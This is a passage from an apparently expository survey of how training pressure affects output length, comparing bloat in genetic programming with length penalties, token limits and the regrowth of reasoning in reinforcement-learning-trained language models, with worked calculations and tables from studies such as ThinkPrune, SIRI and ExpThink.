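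A search avoids this risk if it uses size only to choose between equally fit programs. In *Bounding Bloat in Genetic Programming*, Doerr, Lagodzinski and colleagues (2018) analyse a very simple search with and without this tie-break. The search keeps one tree, mutates a copy, and replaces the tree if the copy is at least as good. In one test problem, the leaves are n variables and their negations, and a variable adds to the fitness if it is present and occurs at least as often as its negation. With the tie-break, the expected number of steps to solve the problem grows in proportion to T + n log n, where T is the number of leaves in the first tree. Without it, the number grows no faster than T log T + n(log n)³.

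For 1,000 variables, the second terms of these two expressions differ by a factor of about 48, ignoring constants. The larger one is only an upper limit, so bloat may add far fewer steps than this factor suggests. But the proof counts steps, not computing time, and a bloated tree takes longer to evaluate at every step.

A tie-break never sacrifices fitness for brevity, so it can't prevent growth that brings tiny improvements, such as the growth in Langdon and Banzhaf's longest runs.

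### The same arithmetic for a language model

The covariance formula carries over to language models if one simplifies how they learn. The following derivation is an inference from the result for programs and does not come from the literature on language models. Suppose training multiplies the probability of every possible response to a question by its reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

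new probability = old probability × reward / mean reward

Multiplying both sides by the length of the response and adding up over all responses gives the new mean length. Subtracting the old mean leaves

change in mean length = Cov(length, reward) / mean reward

This is the same expression as before, with responses in place of programs. A penalty of c per token therefore holds the mean length steady when c = Cov(length, reward)/Var(length).

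In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on a version of the parity problem, which required them to multiply 50 values, each +1 or −1. Most training texts gave only the answer, which takes one token. The rest multiplied one value at a time, which takes 50 tokens. The models learned the long method and used it about as often as it occurred in the training texts. When they gave only the answer, they were still guessing and were right half the time.

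Suppose a quarter of the responses are long. If the model trains only on its correct responses, the long share p becomes 2p/(1 + p), which is 0.4, and the mean length rises from 13.25 tokens to 20.6. The covariance formula gives the same increase, 4.59/0.625 = 7.35. When the researchers switched to reinforcement learning, accuracy rose from chance to 100% after very little training, and the models went from writing one token to writing 50.

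The long method makes the answers right, so this growth isn't bloat. According to the formula, a penalty of about 0.01 per token would stop it, which is the gain in accuracy (0.5) divided by the 49 extra tokens. A model trained with that penalty would have no reason to stop guessing.

Real training differs from this simple reweighting. GRPO takes small steps, and it compares only attempts at the same problem, so only the covariance within each problem matters. If a model writes more on hard problems and also fails them more often, that alone creates no pressure towards brevity. All problems also share the same parameters, so what the model learns from one can change how long it writes on another.

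The original GRPO also divides each response's update by the response's length, which can change whether responses get longer or shorter. Suppose four responses have 1,000, 4,000, 4,000 and 7,000 tokens, and only the two middle ones are right. The covariance of length and reward is zero, so reweighting alone would leave the mean length at 4,000. Dividing by length penalises the 1,000-token failure seven times as heavily as the 7,000-token one, so the short failure loses more probability and the mean rises. Some newer methods remove this effect by dividing by the total number of tokens in the group instead.

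### When shorter answers stop being better

A length penalty in reinforcement learning usually has the form

reward = correctness + λ × length reward

where the length reward is higher for shorter responses and λ sets its strength. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Compression Regularization*, tested two versions. One judges length against a fixed number of tokens, and the other against the other attempts at the same problem. For each version they tried three values of λ and tracked the correlation between length and correctness among attempts at the same problem.

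The correlation was negative at first, meaning that shorter attempts were more often right. As training with the penalty continued, it moved towards zero, so the advantage of shorter attempts shrank while the length penalty stayed the same. A larger λ shortened the responses faster but reduced accuracy more for the same reduction in length.

If shorter attempts are more often right, the covariance formula predicts that training on correctness alone will shorten the responses. The averages over seven maths benchmarks agree with this:

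| Training | Qwen3-8B: accuracy | Qwen3-8B: tokens | Qwen3-4B: accuracy | Qwen3-4B: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 68.9% | 9,250 | 68.4% | 8,809 |
| correctness only | 70.6% | 5,998 | 69.5% | 5,689 |
| penalty against a fixed length | 67.6% | 4,311 | 66.3% | 4,712 |
| penalty against other attempts | 64.4% | 3,967 | 60.3% | 2,993 |
| bonus for the shortest right answer | 71.7% | 5,133 | 71.3% | 4,716 |

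Training without a length penalty made the responses 35% shorter and slightly more accurate. Comparing a penalised model only with the model before training may therefore overstate how much the penalty shortens responses.

The last row is Wang and colleagues' own method, which has no length penalty but gives a bonus to the shortest correct attempt in each group. On the smaller model, it led to almost the same length as the fixed penalty, with accuracy five points higher. One likely reason is that a wrong answer never earns the bonus. If every attempt at a problem is wrong and a penalty applies to all of them, they differ only in length, so training teaches the model to give shorter wrong answers.

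Wang and colleagues define a model as overthinking if the correlation between length and accuracy is negative, and underthinking if it is positive. This definition is too simple. Accuracy fell in their penalised runs while the correlation was still approaching zero, so accuracy may already have fallen a lot by the time the correlation turns positive. A negative correlation also doesn't prove that the extra text is redundant. A model that gets stuck tends to write a lot and then fail, and cutting its attempt short would not make the answer right. The same models did better on hard maths problems the more tokens they were allowed to write.

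### Penalising only solved problems

Li, Duo and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Chain of Thought Compression with One-Domain-to-All Generalization*, apply the penalty only to problems the model has mastered. The model attempts each problem eight times. If even one attempt is wrong, length doesn't count. If all eight are right, attempts up to the median length lose nothing, the longest loses a full point, and those in between lose

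(length − median length) / (longest length − median length)

Suppose the median is 4,000 tokens and the longest attempt has 8,000. An attempt of 5,000 tokens then loses 0.25.

Ordinary GRPO gets no training signal from such problems. This method uses them to train the model to give shorter answers, so it never compares a short wrong answer with a long right one. The approach resembles the tie-break between equally fit programs.

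The main experiment used MiMo-7B-RL, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, and drew a tenth of each training batch from mastered problems. Li and colleagues describe the result as 20% to 40% shorter responses with comparable or higher accuracy. Within this one run, accuracy fell as the savings grew:

| Training step | Reduction in length | Loss of accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 170 | 18.8% | 0.3 |
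| 260 | 28.4% | 1.5 |
| 330 | 34.2% | 2.5 |
| 385 | 37.5% | 2.7 |

They recommend stopping when accuracy begins a sustained decline and then training for correctness again. In other runs, this retraining recovered the lost accuracy, but the responses also regained much of their length. Penalties that started at the same length for every problem, either 18,000 or 26,000 tokens, shortened the responses much more slowly.

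The condition limits which problems receive the penalty, but the model also writes less on problems that nobody has checked for mastery. It was trained for brevity only on maths, yet a version that had lost three points on AIME wrote 35% less on graduate-level science questions, 32% less on programming tasks and 22% less on logic puzzles. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points on the science questions and 1.3 points on the puzzles. It rose by 3.7 points on programming, mainly because 18% of the answers had previously exceeded the length limit and now fitted within it.

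*ExpThink* (Bian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also makes the penalty depend on what the model can already do. It records the shortest correct response so far for each problem. A right answer earns 1 if it is at most 10% longer than that record and 0.5 if it is longer, and a wrong answer earns 0. If the record is 1,000 tokens, a right answer of 1,050 tokens earns 1 and one of 3,000 earns 0.5. This limit drops only when the model finds a shorter correct response.

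They varied the reward for a right answer that is too long, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B:

| Reward for a long right answer | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | Tokens on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.9% | 43.6% | 314 |
| 0.3 | 16.9% | 70.4% | 651 |
| 0.5 | 28.8% | 82.2% | 1,417 |
| 0.7 | 35.8% | 84.8% | 2,343 |
| (before training) | 27.9% | 81.0% | 4,636 |

The first row looks much like a population that has failed under parsimony pressure. When a long right answer gets no more reward than a wrong one, the model gains nothing by working out a problem whose solution is longer than the record, and it ends up giving very short, mostly wrong answers.

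The record may be part of the problem because it never goes back up, so a single lucky guess can set a target that no proper solution can meet. A reward of 0.5 for longer answers reduces the harm, because a full solution still earns more than a failed guess.

### Tightening a limit in stages

A length limit is a cruder control than a penalty. *ThinkPrune* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cuts off each response at a fixed number of tokens during training and rewards it only if the remaining text contains the right answer. The prompt includes the limit. Responses within the limit get no extra reward for being shorter.

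If the limit is far below the model's usual length, almost no attempts finish within it, and the model learns nothing from problems where none do. Hou and colleagues therefore also tried tightening the limit in stages, from 4,000 tokens to 3,000 and then 2,000. After each stage, they took the versions whose accuracy on older AIME problems had dropped by no more than a tenth and kept the one with the shortest responses.

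The table compares this with training at 2,000 tokens from the start. Each cell gives the average accuracy on four maths benchmarks and the average number of tokens. The models could write up to 32,768 tokens in these tests.

| Model | Before | 2,000 from the start | In stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 56.8%, 10,355 | 56.9%, 4,650 | 57.4%, 3,574 |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 65.7%, 5,914 | 61.7%, 3,429 | 63.2%, 3,370 |
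| QwQ-32B | 85.6%, 8,763 | 82.7%, 4,824 | 82.4%, 4,494 |

Tightening in stages helped both small models but not the large one. It also involves more rounds of training, which may explain part of the benefit.

DeepScaleR, which is the first model with further reinforcement learning, lost 2.5 points under the length limit. The first model seemed to lose nothing as its reasoning got shorter, but it had learned only by imitation and still had easy gains to make from reinforcement learning. These gains probably hid the harm done by the limit.

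In one example, Suzanne walks four miles every third day, and the question is the fewest miles she can walk in February. Before training, the model used 453 tokens to restate the problem. It then counted ten walks starting on the 1st, and was still checking whether fewer were possible when it reached 2,000 tokens and had to answer 40. After training, it restated the problem in 166 tokens, tried starting on the 2nd and found the right answer, 36. The limit made the model cut unnecessary text, which left room to check the second starting date.

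When Li and colleagues cut off responses to mastered problems at a length set separately for each problem, training became unstable, and the model wrote longer responses full of meaningless repetition. Hou and colleagues may have avoided this because their limit was the same for every problem and stated in the prompt, whereas a model can't predict a limit that changes from one problem to the next.

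Limits have side effects in genetic programming too. Many systems replace a child that is too large with a copy of its parent. Parents close to the limit produce oversized children most often, so the system copies them most often, and the population fills with programs just under the limit. Langdon and Poli (1997), in *Price's Theorem and the MAX Problem*, confirm that size limits and crossover together can make a population settle on an inferior solution, even if its programs remain varied. Many such populations could still reach the best solution if the run lasted long enough.

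### Starting the penalty early or late

The same penalty can succeed or fail depending on when it begins. Tsilivis and colleagues showed this with a variant of the parity problem that has 15 values. A tenth of the training texts contained every intermediate product, which takes 15 tokens. Another tenth contained every other product, which takes 8, and the rest contained only the answer. The model learned the 15-token method early and the 8-token method much later, because each step of the shorter method has to combine more values.

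The researchers then switched to reinforcement learning from two checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model in training. The late checkpoint, saved after 50,000 steps of ordinary training, could use both methods, while the early one, saved after 5,000 steps, could use only the longer method. Without a length penalty, reinforcement learning made both versions accurate, and almost all of the early one's answers were 15 tokens long. When the researchers repeated the training with a penalty of 0.4 × length/15, the model from the late checkpoint became accurate and brief, but training from the early checkpoint failed.

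They explain that the early model had no reliable shorter method to switch to. The average rewards, worked out here from the set-up, support this explanation:

| Response | Tokens | Average reward, early | Average reward, late |
|---|---|---|---|
| every product | 15 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| every other product | 8 | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| answer only | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

At the late checkpoint, the 8-token method clearly gets the highest reward. At the early one, writing out every product still gets slightly more reward than guessing, so the penalty doesn't make failure inevitable. But the model uses the two longer methods equally often, so continuing past the first token earns an average of 0.44, while stopping there earns 0.47. Training may therefore teach the model to stop before it learns which of the two works.

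A penalty can therefore favour a shorter method only if the search already produces it and it works often enough to earn the reward. If the penalty begins too early, it may eliminate a long method that the model could have learned from. Shortening afterwards avoids this risk because the search has already found a solution, but the search has to process all the extra length, and a bloated run may fail before it finds anything.

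The difference in total computation depends on what would have happened without the penalty. Subtracting c × size takes almost no time, whereas Wong and Zhang's algebraic rules could take as much time as they saved. Likewise, a penalty adds little computation to reinforcement learning that a developer would do anyway, and the attempts take less computation as they get shorter. If the model is already finished, however, shortening its reasoning with reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation. ThinkPrune samples 16 attempts at each of 2,470 problems, so a single pass at the 4,000-token limit generates up to 158 million tokens. Fine-tuning on shortened traces can use just one trace per problem. The total computation for a penalty also includes the runs used to find a suitable strength and those that collapse.

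A length penalty also changes the risk of losing necessary steps. The model has to write the short trace itself, so it can't rely on results left over from deleted text, as it can when it reads a pruned trace. But the reward checks only the final answers to the training problems, and a step that is unnecessary on most of them may be essential on a harder problem. After ThinkPrune's three stages, QwQ-32B had lost 1.3 points on MATH-500 and 6.3 on AIME 2024.

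## How reasoning lengthens again when a limit is lifted

ThinkPrune tightened its length limit from one stage to the next. Other developers have instead trained a model under a tight limit and then loosened it. Their results show how much of the lost length returns and what the model gains from it.

### Raising the limit in stages

In February 2025, Luo, Tan and colleagues released DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, one of the models that ThinkPrune later shortened. They had trained DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on about 40,000 competition maths problems, rewarding only correct answers. They limited responses to 8,000 tokens for the first 1,040 steps, 16,000 until step 1,520, and 24,000 after that, starting low to save computing time. The training took 3,800 GPU-hours, whereas they estimated that repeating DeepSeek-R1's training on a model of this size, with responses of 32,000 tokens, would take at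 least 70,000.

DeepScaleR's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 22.9% to 33% under the first length limit and finished at 43.1%, according to Hugging Face's *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*. (The page gives 43% for the end of the second stage but 38% for the start of the third, so one of the two figures is probably wrong.) Responses became much shorter in the first stage and never fully returned to their original length. In *SIRI*, Wen, Bai and colleagues (2025) tested the finished model and the original with a limit of 16,384 tokens. On AIME 2024, the finished model averaged 8,585 tokens and the original 12,333, even though the last limit in training was three times the first.

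*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that at first lost accuracy when trained under an 8,000-token limit, then recovered it after 1,000 to 2,000 steps. When the limit doubled to 16,000 tokens, the average response grew from 4,000 tokens to about 6,500 within 500 steps, and accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 55% to 62%. Length and accuracy then levelled off, with the average response still far below the new limit. Raising the limit to 24,000 and 32,000 tokens led to a similar pattern.

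A limit can also be so tight that loosening it doesn't restore the lost accuracy. Xu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners*, trained Qwen3-4B under limits of 4,000, 8,000 and then 16,000 tokens. Its accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 68.3% before this training to 48.6% after it, though more training at 16,000 tokens might have closed the gap.

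### Cycling between 8,000 and 16,000 tokens

SIRI loosens and tightens the limit repeatedly. As in ThinkPrune, a response earns its reward of 1 only if the right answer appears within the first L tokens. L follows a cosine wave:

L = (16,384 + 8,192)/2 + (16,384 − 8,192)/2 × cos(2πt/640)

The limit starts at 16,384 tokens, falls to 8,192 at training step 320 and is back at 16,384 at step 640. Wen and colleagues ran three such cycles, starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as DeepScaleR and using the same problems.

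This reward includes no bonus for length, but changing L can still determine whether training shortens or lengthens responses. Suppose four attempts at a problem would run to 3,000, 5,000, 6,000 and 10,000 tokens, an average of 6,000, and only the 5,000-token and 10,000-token attempts are right. With L at 8,192, only the 5,000-token attempt earns a reward. It is shorter than average, so training shortens the responses. With L at 16,384, both right attempts earn 1. They average 7,500 tokens, so training lengthens the responses.

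Response length reached its highs and lows 100 to 200 training steps after the limit did, presumably because each step changes the model only slightly. According to the formula, the limit had already risen back to between 10,000 and 14,000 tokens when responses were shortest.

The table shows accuracy and average length before training and at the two ends of the third expansion:

| Benchmark | Before training | After third compression | After third expansion |
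|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 28.2%, 12,333 | 40.4%, 7,093 | 43.6%, 10,049 |
| AIME 2025 | 21.5%, 12,264 | 29.6%, 6,509 | 32.2%, 9,739 |
| AMC | 61.8%, 8,449 | 74.6%, 4,700 | 75.9%, 7,396 |
| MATH-500 | 82.4%, 4,745 | 87.7%, 2,881 | 88.4%, 4,633 |

On AIME 2024, the model's reasoning regained 56% of the length it had lost, and accuracy rose by 3.2 points. On MATH-500, which is much easier, it regained 94% of the lost length, but accuracy rose by only 0.7 points. The larger 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 also lengthened, from 2,452 tokens to 3,378, with a gain of only 0.2 points.

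Stopping every response at 16,384 tokens understates the original model's length on hard problems. Xu and colleagues allowed 32,000 tokens and measured an average of 16,700 on AIME 2024, so the share regained there may be smaller than 56%. But the third cycle ended just as the limit reached its maximum, and given the delay, length may still have been rising.

The growth on MATH-500 is the closest thing here to bloat. Responses that average 2,881 tokens seldom come near a limit of 8,192, so lifting the limit gave the model hardly any new way to earn reward on such problems. The model had learned to write more on hard problems, and this probably spilled over to MATH-500. *Anti-Length Shift* (2026) reports that models increasingly add unnecessary reasoning to trivial questions during reinforcement learning. Its remedy cuts only the extremely long responses, and only in groups where every attempt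 is right. Still, the SIRI model was six points more accurate on MATH-500 than before training, at nearly its original length, so it had not simply gone back to its old reasoning.

### What repeated compression leaves behind

The compressed checkpoints improved with each cycle, even though outputs grew longer again between compressions. On AIME 2024, they scored 33.3%, 38.1% and 40.4%, while their average output length fell from 8,065 tokens to 7,266 and then 7,093. Wen and colleagues conclude that compression condenses the reasoning and leaves the model room to explore in the next expansion.

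Some of that improvement would have come from extra training under any schedule. As a control, Wen and colleagues trained the same model at 8,000 tokens for 320 steps and then only at 16,000, for a similar total time. This model scored 42.8% on AIME 2024 with 10,453 tokens and 88.1% on MATH-500 with 4,223. The SIRI model after its third expansion was slightly more accurate on both, a little shorter on AIME and 10% longer on MATH-500. Two further compressions had therefore hardly changed the final length. The practical benefit of cycling is mainly the compressed checkpoint, which keeps most of the accuracy at about 70% of the length on AIME 2024.

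*FastCuRL* (2025) alternated compression and extension before SIRI did. Each round is meant to remove redundant steps and strengthen the necessary ones.

The model loses more accuracy during compression when the limit falls faster. Accuracy dropped sharply with cycles of 320 or 480 steps, but only mildly with 640 steps. Wen and colleagues also tried switching directly between the two limits. The sudden drop did more harm than a gradual decline, but the full half-cycle at 16,000 tokens that followed raised both length and accuracy more than the gradual schedule did.

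In the model's AIME 2024 responses, the word "wait", which usually introduces a check or a change of mind, became much rarer during the third compression, between steps 1,280 and 1,600, and returned during the expansion that followed, between steps 1,600 and 1,920. "Alternatively", "so" and "compute" stayed about as frequent throughout. This happened in both right and wrong responses, so most of the change seems to be in how often the model goes back over its work.

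In correct responses, the word frequencies at steps 1,280 and 1,920 were almost identical, although the later model was more accurate. Wen and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the model learned during compression to fit more information into the same space. A word count can't establish that, because it measures how often the model stops to check, not how often a check catches a mistake.

### Entropy and connecting words

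Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Entropy-Guided Reasoning Compression*, propose that reasoning lengthens again because two training goals push entropy, the model's uncertainty about the next token, in opposite directions. Training for short responses lowers entropy because the model concentrates on a few concise ways of writing a solution. Training for accuracy accepts any route to the right answer, which raises entropy and lengthens the reasoning. They call this opposition an entropy conflict.

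One explanation traces the lengthening to individual tokens. Many of the tokens with the highest entropy are connecting words such as "then", "therefore" and "alternatively", which tend to open a new step. These tokens also receive the largest updates. When training rewards a token that had probability p, it raises the token's score in proportion to 1 − p, so a "therefore" with a probability of 0.4 gets an update twelve times as large as a digit with a probability of 0.95 (0.6 versus 0.05). On this account, successful attempts make connecting words more common, which adds steps, and the longer text contains still more uncertain tokens.

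Large updates alone can't lengthen the reasoning, though. Suppose the model has finished a calculation and writes "therefore" with probability 0.6 or stops with probability 0.4, and the answer is right either way. Training pushes the score of "therefore" up by 0.4 in 60% of attempts and down by 0.6 in the other 40%, so the changes cancel exactly. Apart from chance, connecting words spread only if attempts that contain them succeed more often, as in the covariance formula. High entropy makes length change faster, but whether length grows or shrinks depends on how it relates to success.

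Zhu and colleagues tested the conflict by training for both goals at once. In each batch, they used the problems that the model solved in at least half of its attempts to shorten its responses, and the rest to improve accuracy. After 400 steps, another 400 shortened the responses only slightly. Responses became much shorter when they trained for the two goals one after the other, so the combined training had stalled before reaching the shortest length the model could manage. This is good evidence that the goals interfere with each other, but it doesn't show that connecting words are the reason.

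Their own method puts compression first. In that stage, a response that exceeds 4,096 tokens without an answer earns nothing, and shorter right answers count for more. The next stage samples more varied responses and mainly rewards accuracy. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, they compared the two possible orders:

| Training | MATH | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| none | 87.2%, 5,485 tokens | 84.6%, 1,909 tokens |
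| compression, then accuracy | 87.4%, 1,180 tokens | 87.2%, 586 tokens |
| accuracy only | 87.6%, 1,992 tokens | 86.8%, 714 tokens |
| accuracy, then compression | 83.6%, 1,089 tokens | 80.9%, 460 tokens |

Further training for accuracy seems to repair the damage from compression, since accuracy fell only when compression came last. The table is weaker evidence on whether responses would lengthen again without a length penalty, because the accuracy stage still subtracts 0.25 from the reward for every 1,000 tokens beyond the threshold. The third row shows that this stage also shortens responses considerably on its own.

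SIRI's records partly fit the account. Entropy fell while the limit tightened and rose slowly while it loosened. But entropy also rose and fell repeatedly in the control model, whose limit stayed at 16,000 tokens, so changes in the limit can't be the only cause of such swings.

### When a model leaves the extra room unused

*Kimi K2.5* (2026), the technical report on a trillion-parameter language model, notes that models trained under rigid token budgets often keep their reasoning short on complex problems even when they are later allowed more tokens. The report calls this length-overfitting.

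This is consistent with the regrowth in SIRI, because the effect of lifting a limit depends on whether training continues. If a user allows a finished model longer responses, its parameters don't change, and it still stops where it learned to stop. After ThinkPrune's training, for instance, the small models left most of their available tokens unused. If training continues under the higher limit, long correct answers start to earn reward, and the model learns to give longer responses.

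Kimi's developers use a method called Toggle, which switches between two rewards every m training steps:

- In the budget-limited phase, a right answer earns its reward only if it stays within the problem's budget, unless the model's share of right attempts at that problem is below a threshold λ.
- In the standard phase, every right answer within the general maximum length earns its reward.

The budget for each problem is a chosen percentile of the lengths of the model's correct answers to it, measured once at the start. Suppose the budget is 3,000 tokens and λ, the accuracy threshold for applying it, is 0.5. If the model gets six of eight attempts right, a correct answer of 4,000 tokens gets a reward of 0 in the budget-limited phase and 1 in the standard phase. If the model gets only three right, the same answer gets a reward of 1 in both phases.

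On the earlier model K2 Thinking, Toggle reduced output by 25% to 30% on average, with a negligible effect on performance. Repeated checks and mechanical calculations became much rarer. Training only on maths and programming also shortened responses to science and general-knowledge questions. Output thus stayed substantially shorter despite regular phases without a budget. But the comparison covers only the model before and after the whole procedure, so it doesn't show how much length rises in each of those phases.

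### Further training after other kinds of shortening

SIRI shortens reasoning by limiting response length during reinforcement learning, not by fine-tuning the model on edited traces. Length may return less readily after such fine-tuning, because pruned or rewritten traces teach the model a different way of writing. A limit makes long responses rarer, but the model has recently written them and can produce them again. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model on shortened traces and then resume reinforcement learning with no control on length. Rakotonirina and colleagues follow such fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, but they add a length penalty.

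Xu and colleagues come closer with a preparatory stage that they call thinking-free policy initialisation. They end each prompt with an empty thinking section, so the model goes straight to its answer and writes only brief working there. Reinforcement learning then rewards right answers in this format, under limits that rise in stages. For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, the results without a thinking section were as follows:

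| Limit in training | AIME 2024 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| (before training) | 12.4%, 5,700 tokens | 4.2%, 900 tokens |
| 2,000 tokens | 21.9%, 1,600 tokens | 32.9%, 800 tokens |
| 4,000 tokens | 31.5%, 3,400 tokens | 35.3%, 1,600 tokens |
| 8,000 tokens | 37.5%, 5,300 tokens | 35.6%, 2,600 tokens |

GPQA-Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and this model trained only on maths. Its score of 4.2% before training is far below chance on multiple-choice questions, so it probably reflects answers in the wrong format. Each increase in length came with a large gain on AIME, but the last 1,000 tokens added 0.3 points on the science questions, much like the regrowth on MATH-500.

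The preparatory stage also shortens the model's ordinary reasoning, with the thinking section restored. When Xu and colleagues continued with standard reinforcement learning, the average response on the training problems started at 6,000 tokens and stayed below 7,000. Without the preparatory stage, it started above 9,000, fell to about 7,500 within 300 steps and stayed near that level. Responses therefore grew little after being shortened, at least in this run. But the two averages also converged, from more than 3,000 tokens apart to perhaps 1,000, so the later training seems to push responses towards a certain length whether they start above or below it.

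The share of steps spent on verification changed in a similar way to the "wait" tokens in SIRI. In ordinary thinking mode, it dropped quickly under the 2,000-token limit, grew steadily under the next limit and rose sharply under the last.

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, measured length and accuracy in a much larger model, GPT-OSS-120B. They first shortened its reasoning on science questions with the penalty that Li, Duo and colleagues apply only to mastered problems. They then trained it further without that penalty. This second stage did not reward right answers. It rewarded a trace if the model's output was easier to predict from it than from the other traces for the same question, and it limited how much the outputs could change. The table gives accuracy and median length for the looser of two such limits:

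| Model | AIME | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| original | 77.9%, 2,646 | 50.4%, 881 | 78.6%, 258 |
| original, trained further | 80.8%, 3,331 | 49.6%, 1,269 | 79.0%, 347 |
| 100 steps of compression | 60.8%, 1,583 | 46.5%, 367 | 76.7%, 115 |
| the same, trained further | 71.7%, 2,422 | 46.3%, 688 | 78.0%, 208 |
| 200 steps of compression | 58.8%, 1,255 | 44.3%, 261 | 75.5%, 89 |
| the same, trained further | 64.2%, 1,637 | 46.6%, 384 | 76.7%, 119 |

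Anwar and colleagues say that compression slightly hurts performance, which fits the last two columns but not the 19-point loss on AIME. After 200 steps of compression, further training restored a little over a quarter of both the lost length and the lost accuracy on AIME. After 100 steps, it restored 79% of the length and 63% of the accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, further training after 100 steps of compression nearly doubled the length of the model's reasoning but did not improve its accuracy.

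The same training also lengthened the original model's reasoning, by 26% to 44%, so compression doesn't account for all of this growth. Reasoning grew only slightly more, by 30% to 47%, in the model compressed for 200 steps, but by 53% to 87% in the one compressed for 100. Under the tighter of the two limits, it grew by less than 10% in the original model and by 18% to 43% in both compressed models. Reasoning thus seems to lengthen more readily in compressed models, but less so after longer compression, possibly because longer compression leaves fewer long traces for the later training to reinforce. This training didn't reward accuracy, and a stage that did might have lengthened reasoning by more or by less.

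Of these experiments, only one, by Tsilivis and colleagues, begins with supervised fine-tuning. Besides their parity experiments, they fine-tuned pretrained models on maths problems, including GSM8K. Only a small share of the training texts contained a full chain of thought. The resulting models wrote much shorter responses on average than models trained on full chains, and were less accurate. Once reinforcement learning began, they quickly caught up in accuracy, and their responses grew longer. The models that had seen the fewest full chains improved most in relative terms.

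Reasoning can therefore grow longer again after fine-tuning, and in this case the added length was useful. But the average was shorter because most texts left out the reasoning, while the rest kept every step. Reinforcement learning only had to make the model use a method it had just practised more often. Compressed traces may contain no complete example of the long method, so the model would have to recover it from earlier training or rediscover it. A synthetic experiment on merged steps comes closer to that case.

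## How reinforcement learning reopens steps that fine-tuning had merged

In a controlled 2026 experiment, researchers fine-tuned language models on arithmetic traces in which every step merged two operations. They then used reinforcement learning to train the models on problems with an odd number of operations, so pairing the operations always left one over.

### Three ways to write the same calculation

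Each problem is a chain of additions, subtractions and multiplications modulo 23. This means that only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 24 becomes 1 and −1 becomes 22, and the numbers stay small however long the chain is. The sentences come in random order with irrelevant ones mixed in, so the model also has to find the chain. An invented problem with five operations might read:

> The number of keys equals the number of maps times 3. The number of spoons equals 4. The number of cups equals the number of pens times 4. The number of bells equals the number of keys minus 2. The number of pens equals 3. The number of maps equals the number of hats plus 4. The number of hats equals the number of cups times 2. What is the number of bells?

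The researchers compared three trace formats. Here they are for this problem, slightly condensed, with two operations per step in the second and third:

| Explicit | Composed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| pens = 3 | pens = 3 | pens = 3 |
| cups = 3 × 4 = 12 | | |
| hats = 12 × 2 = 1 | hats = 3 × 4 × 2 = 1 | hats = 12 × 2 = 1 |
| maps = 1 + 4 = 5 | | |
| keys = 5 × 3 = 15 | keys = (1 + 4) × 3 = 15 | keys = 5 × 3 = 15 |
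| bells = 15 − 2 = 13 | bells = 15 − 2 = 13 | bells = 15 − 2 = 13 |

An explicit trace contains every operation and every result. A composed trace contains every operation but omits the intermediate results, so the model has to get from 3 × 4 × 2 to 1 without writing 12. An implicit trace shows only the last operation of each step. The 12 in its second line comes from an operation that isn't in the trace, so before writing it the model has to find the sentence about cups, combine it with the number of pens and multiply.

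The compression granularity is 1 for explicit traces, and the researchers used 2, 4 and 8 operations per step for the other two formats. Their own example has eight operations and gives each quantity a two-letter label. Counting its words, numbers and signs shows how much each format saves:

| Operations per step | Composed | Implicit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (explicit) | 138 | 138 |
| 2 | 90 | 58 |
| 4 | 66 | 34 |
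| 8 | 54 | 22 |

Composed traces save less because they still have to list all eight operations, even when a single step contains them all.

### How much data merged steps need

The researchers fine-tuned five Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, and three Llama 3 models, with 1 to 8 billion. The training problems had 8, 16 or 24 operations, and the test problems had between 32 and 104. The training sets ranged from 6,000 problems to several hundred thousand.

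The more operations a step merged, the more data the models needed. This may be because merging operations increases the number of possible steps. In the researchers' examples, the second number in each operation is between 1 and 4, so there are at most 12 different operations, and a step can start from any of 23 values. The average training problem has 16 operations.

| Operations per step | Different steps possible (at most) | Steps in 6,000 problems |
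|---|---|---|
| 1 | 276 | 96,000 |
| 2 | 3,312 | 48,000 |
| 4 | 476,928 | 24,000 |

With one operation per step, a model sees each case hundreds of times, but with four it never sees most cases. It can avoid learning every case separately by learning the single operations and chaining them internally, but coarse traces give it no direct practice in those operations. The result agrees with the mathematical analysis of the parity problem by Li, Li and colleagues, in which the number of examples needed also rose steeply with the number of operations per step.

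Composed and implicit traces had different effects when data was scarce. The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, either once on 384,000 problems or 64 times on the same 6,000, so the total number of training examples was equal. Repetition helped models trained on composed traces but harmed those trained on implicit ones, and those models tended to memorise.

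The formats probably explain this. A composed step such as 3 × 4 × 2 = 1 contains everything needed to work out its result, so a model trained on it 64 times still practices arithmetic. In the implicit step 12 × 2 = 1, the 12 depends on a sentence elsewhere in the problem, but a model that has seen the problem many times can memorize that 12 comes next.

The researchers recommend composed traces and several passes through the data when there are few distinct problems. More passes might also have helped Griot and colleagues' students, but perhaps only where the compressor had kept the operations. C3oT's shortened solution to the problem about Natalia's clips, for instance, leaves out even more than an implicit trace does.

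### The operation left over

A model trained on steps of two operations each could solve problems longer than those in its training, provided the number of operations was even. When the number was odd, its accuracy stayed near chance, about 4% with 23 possible answers.

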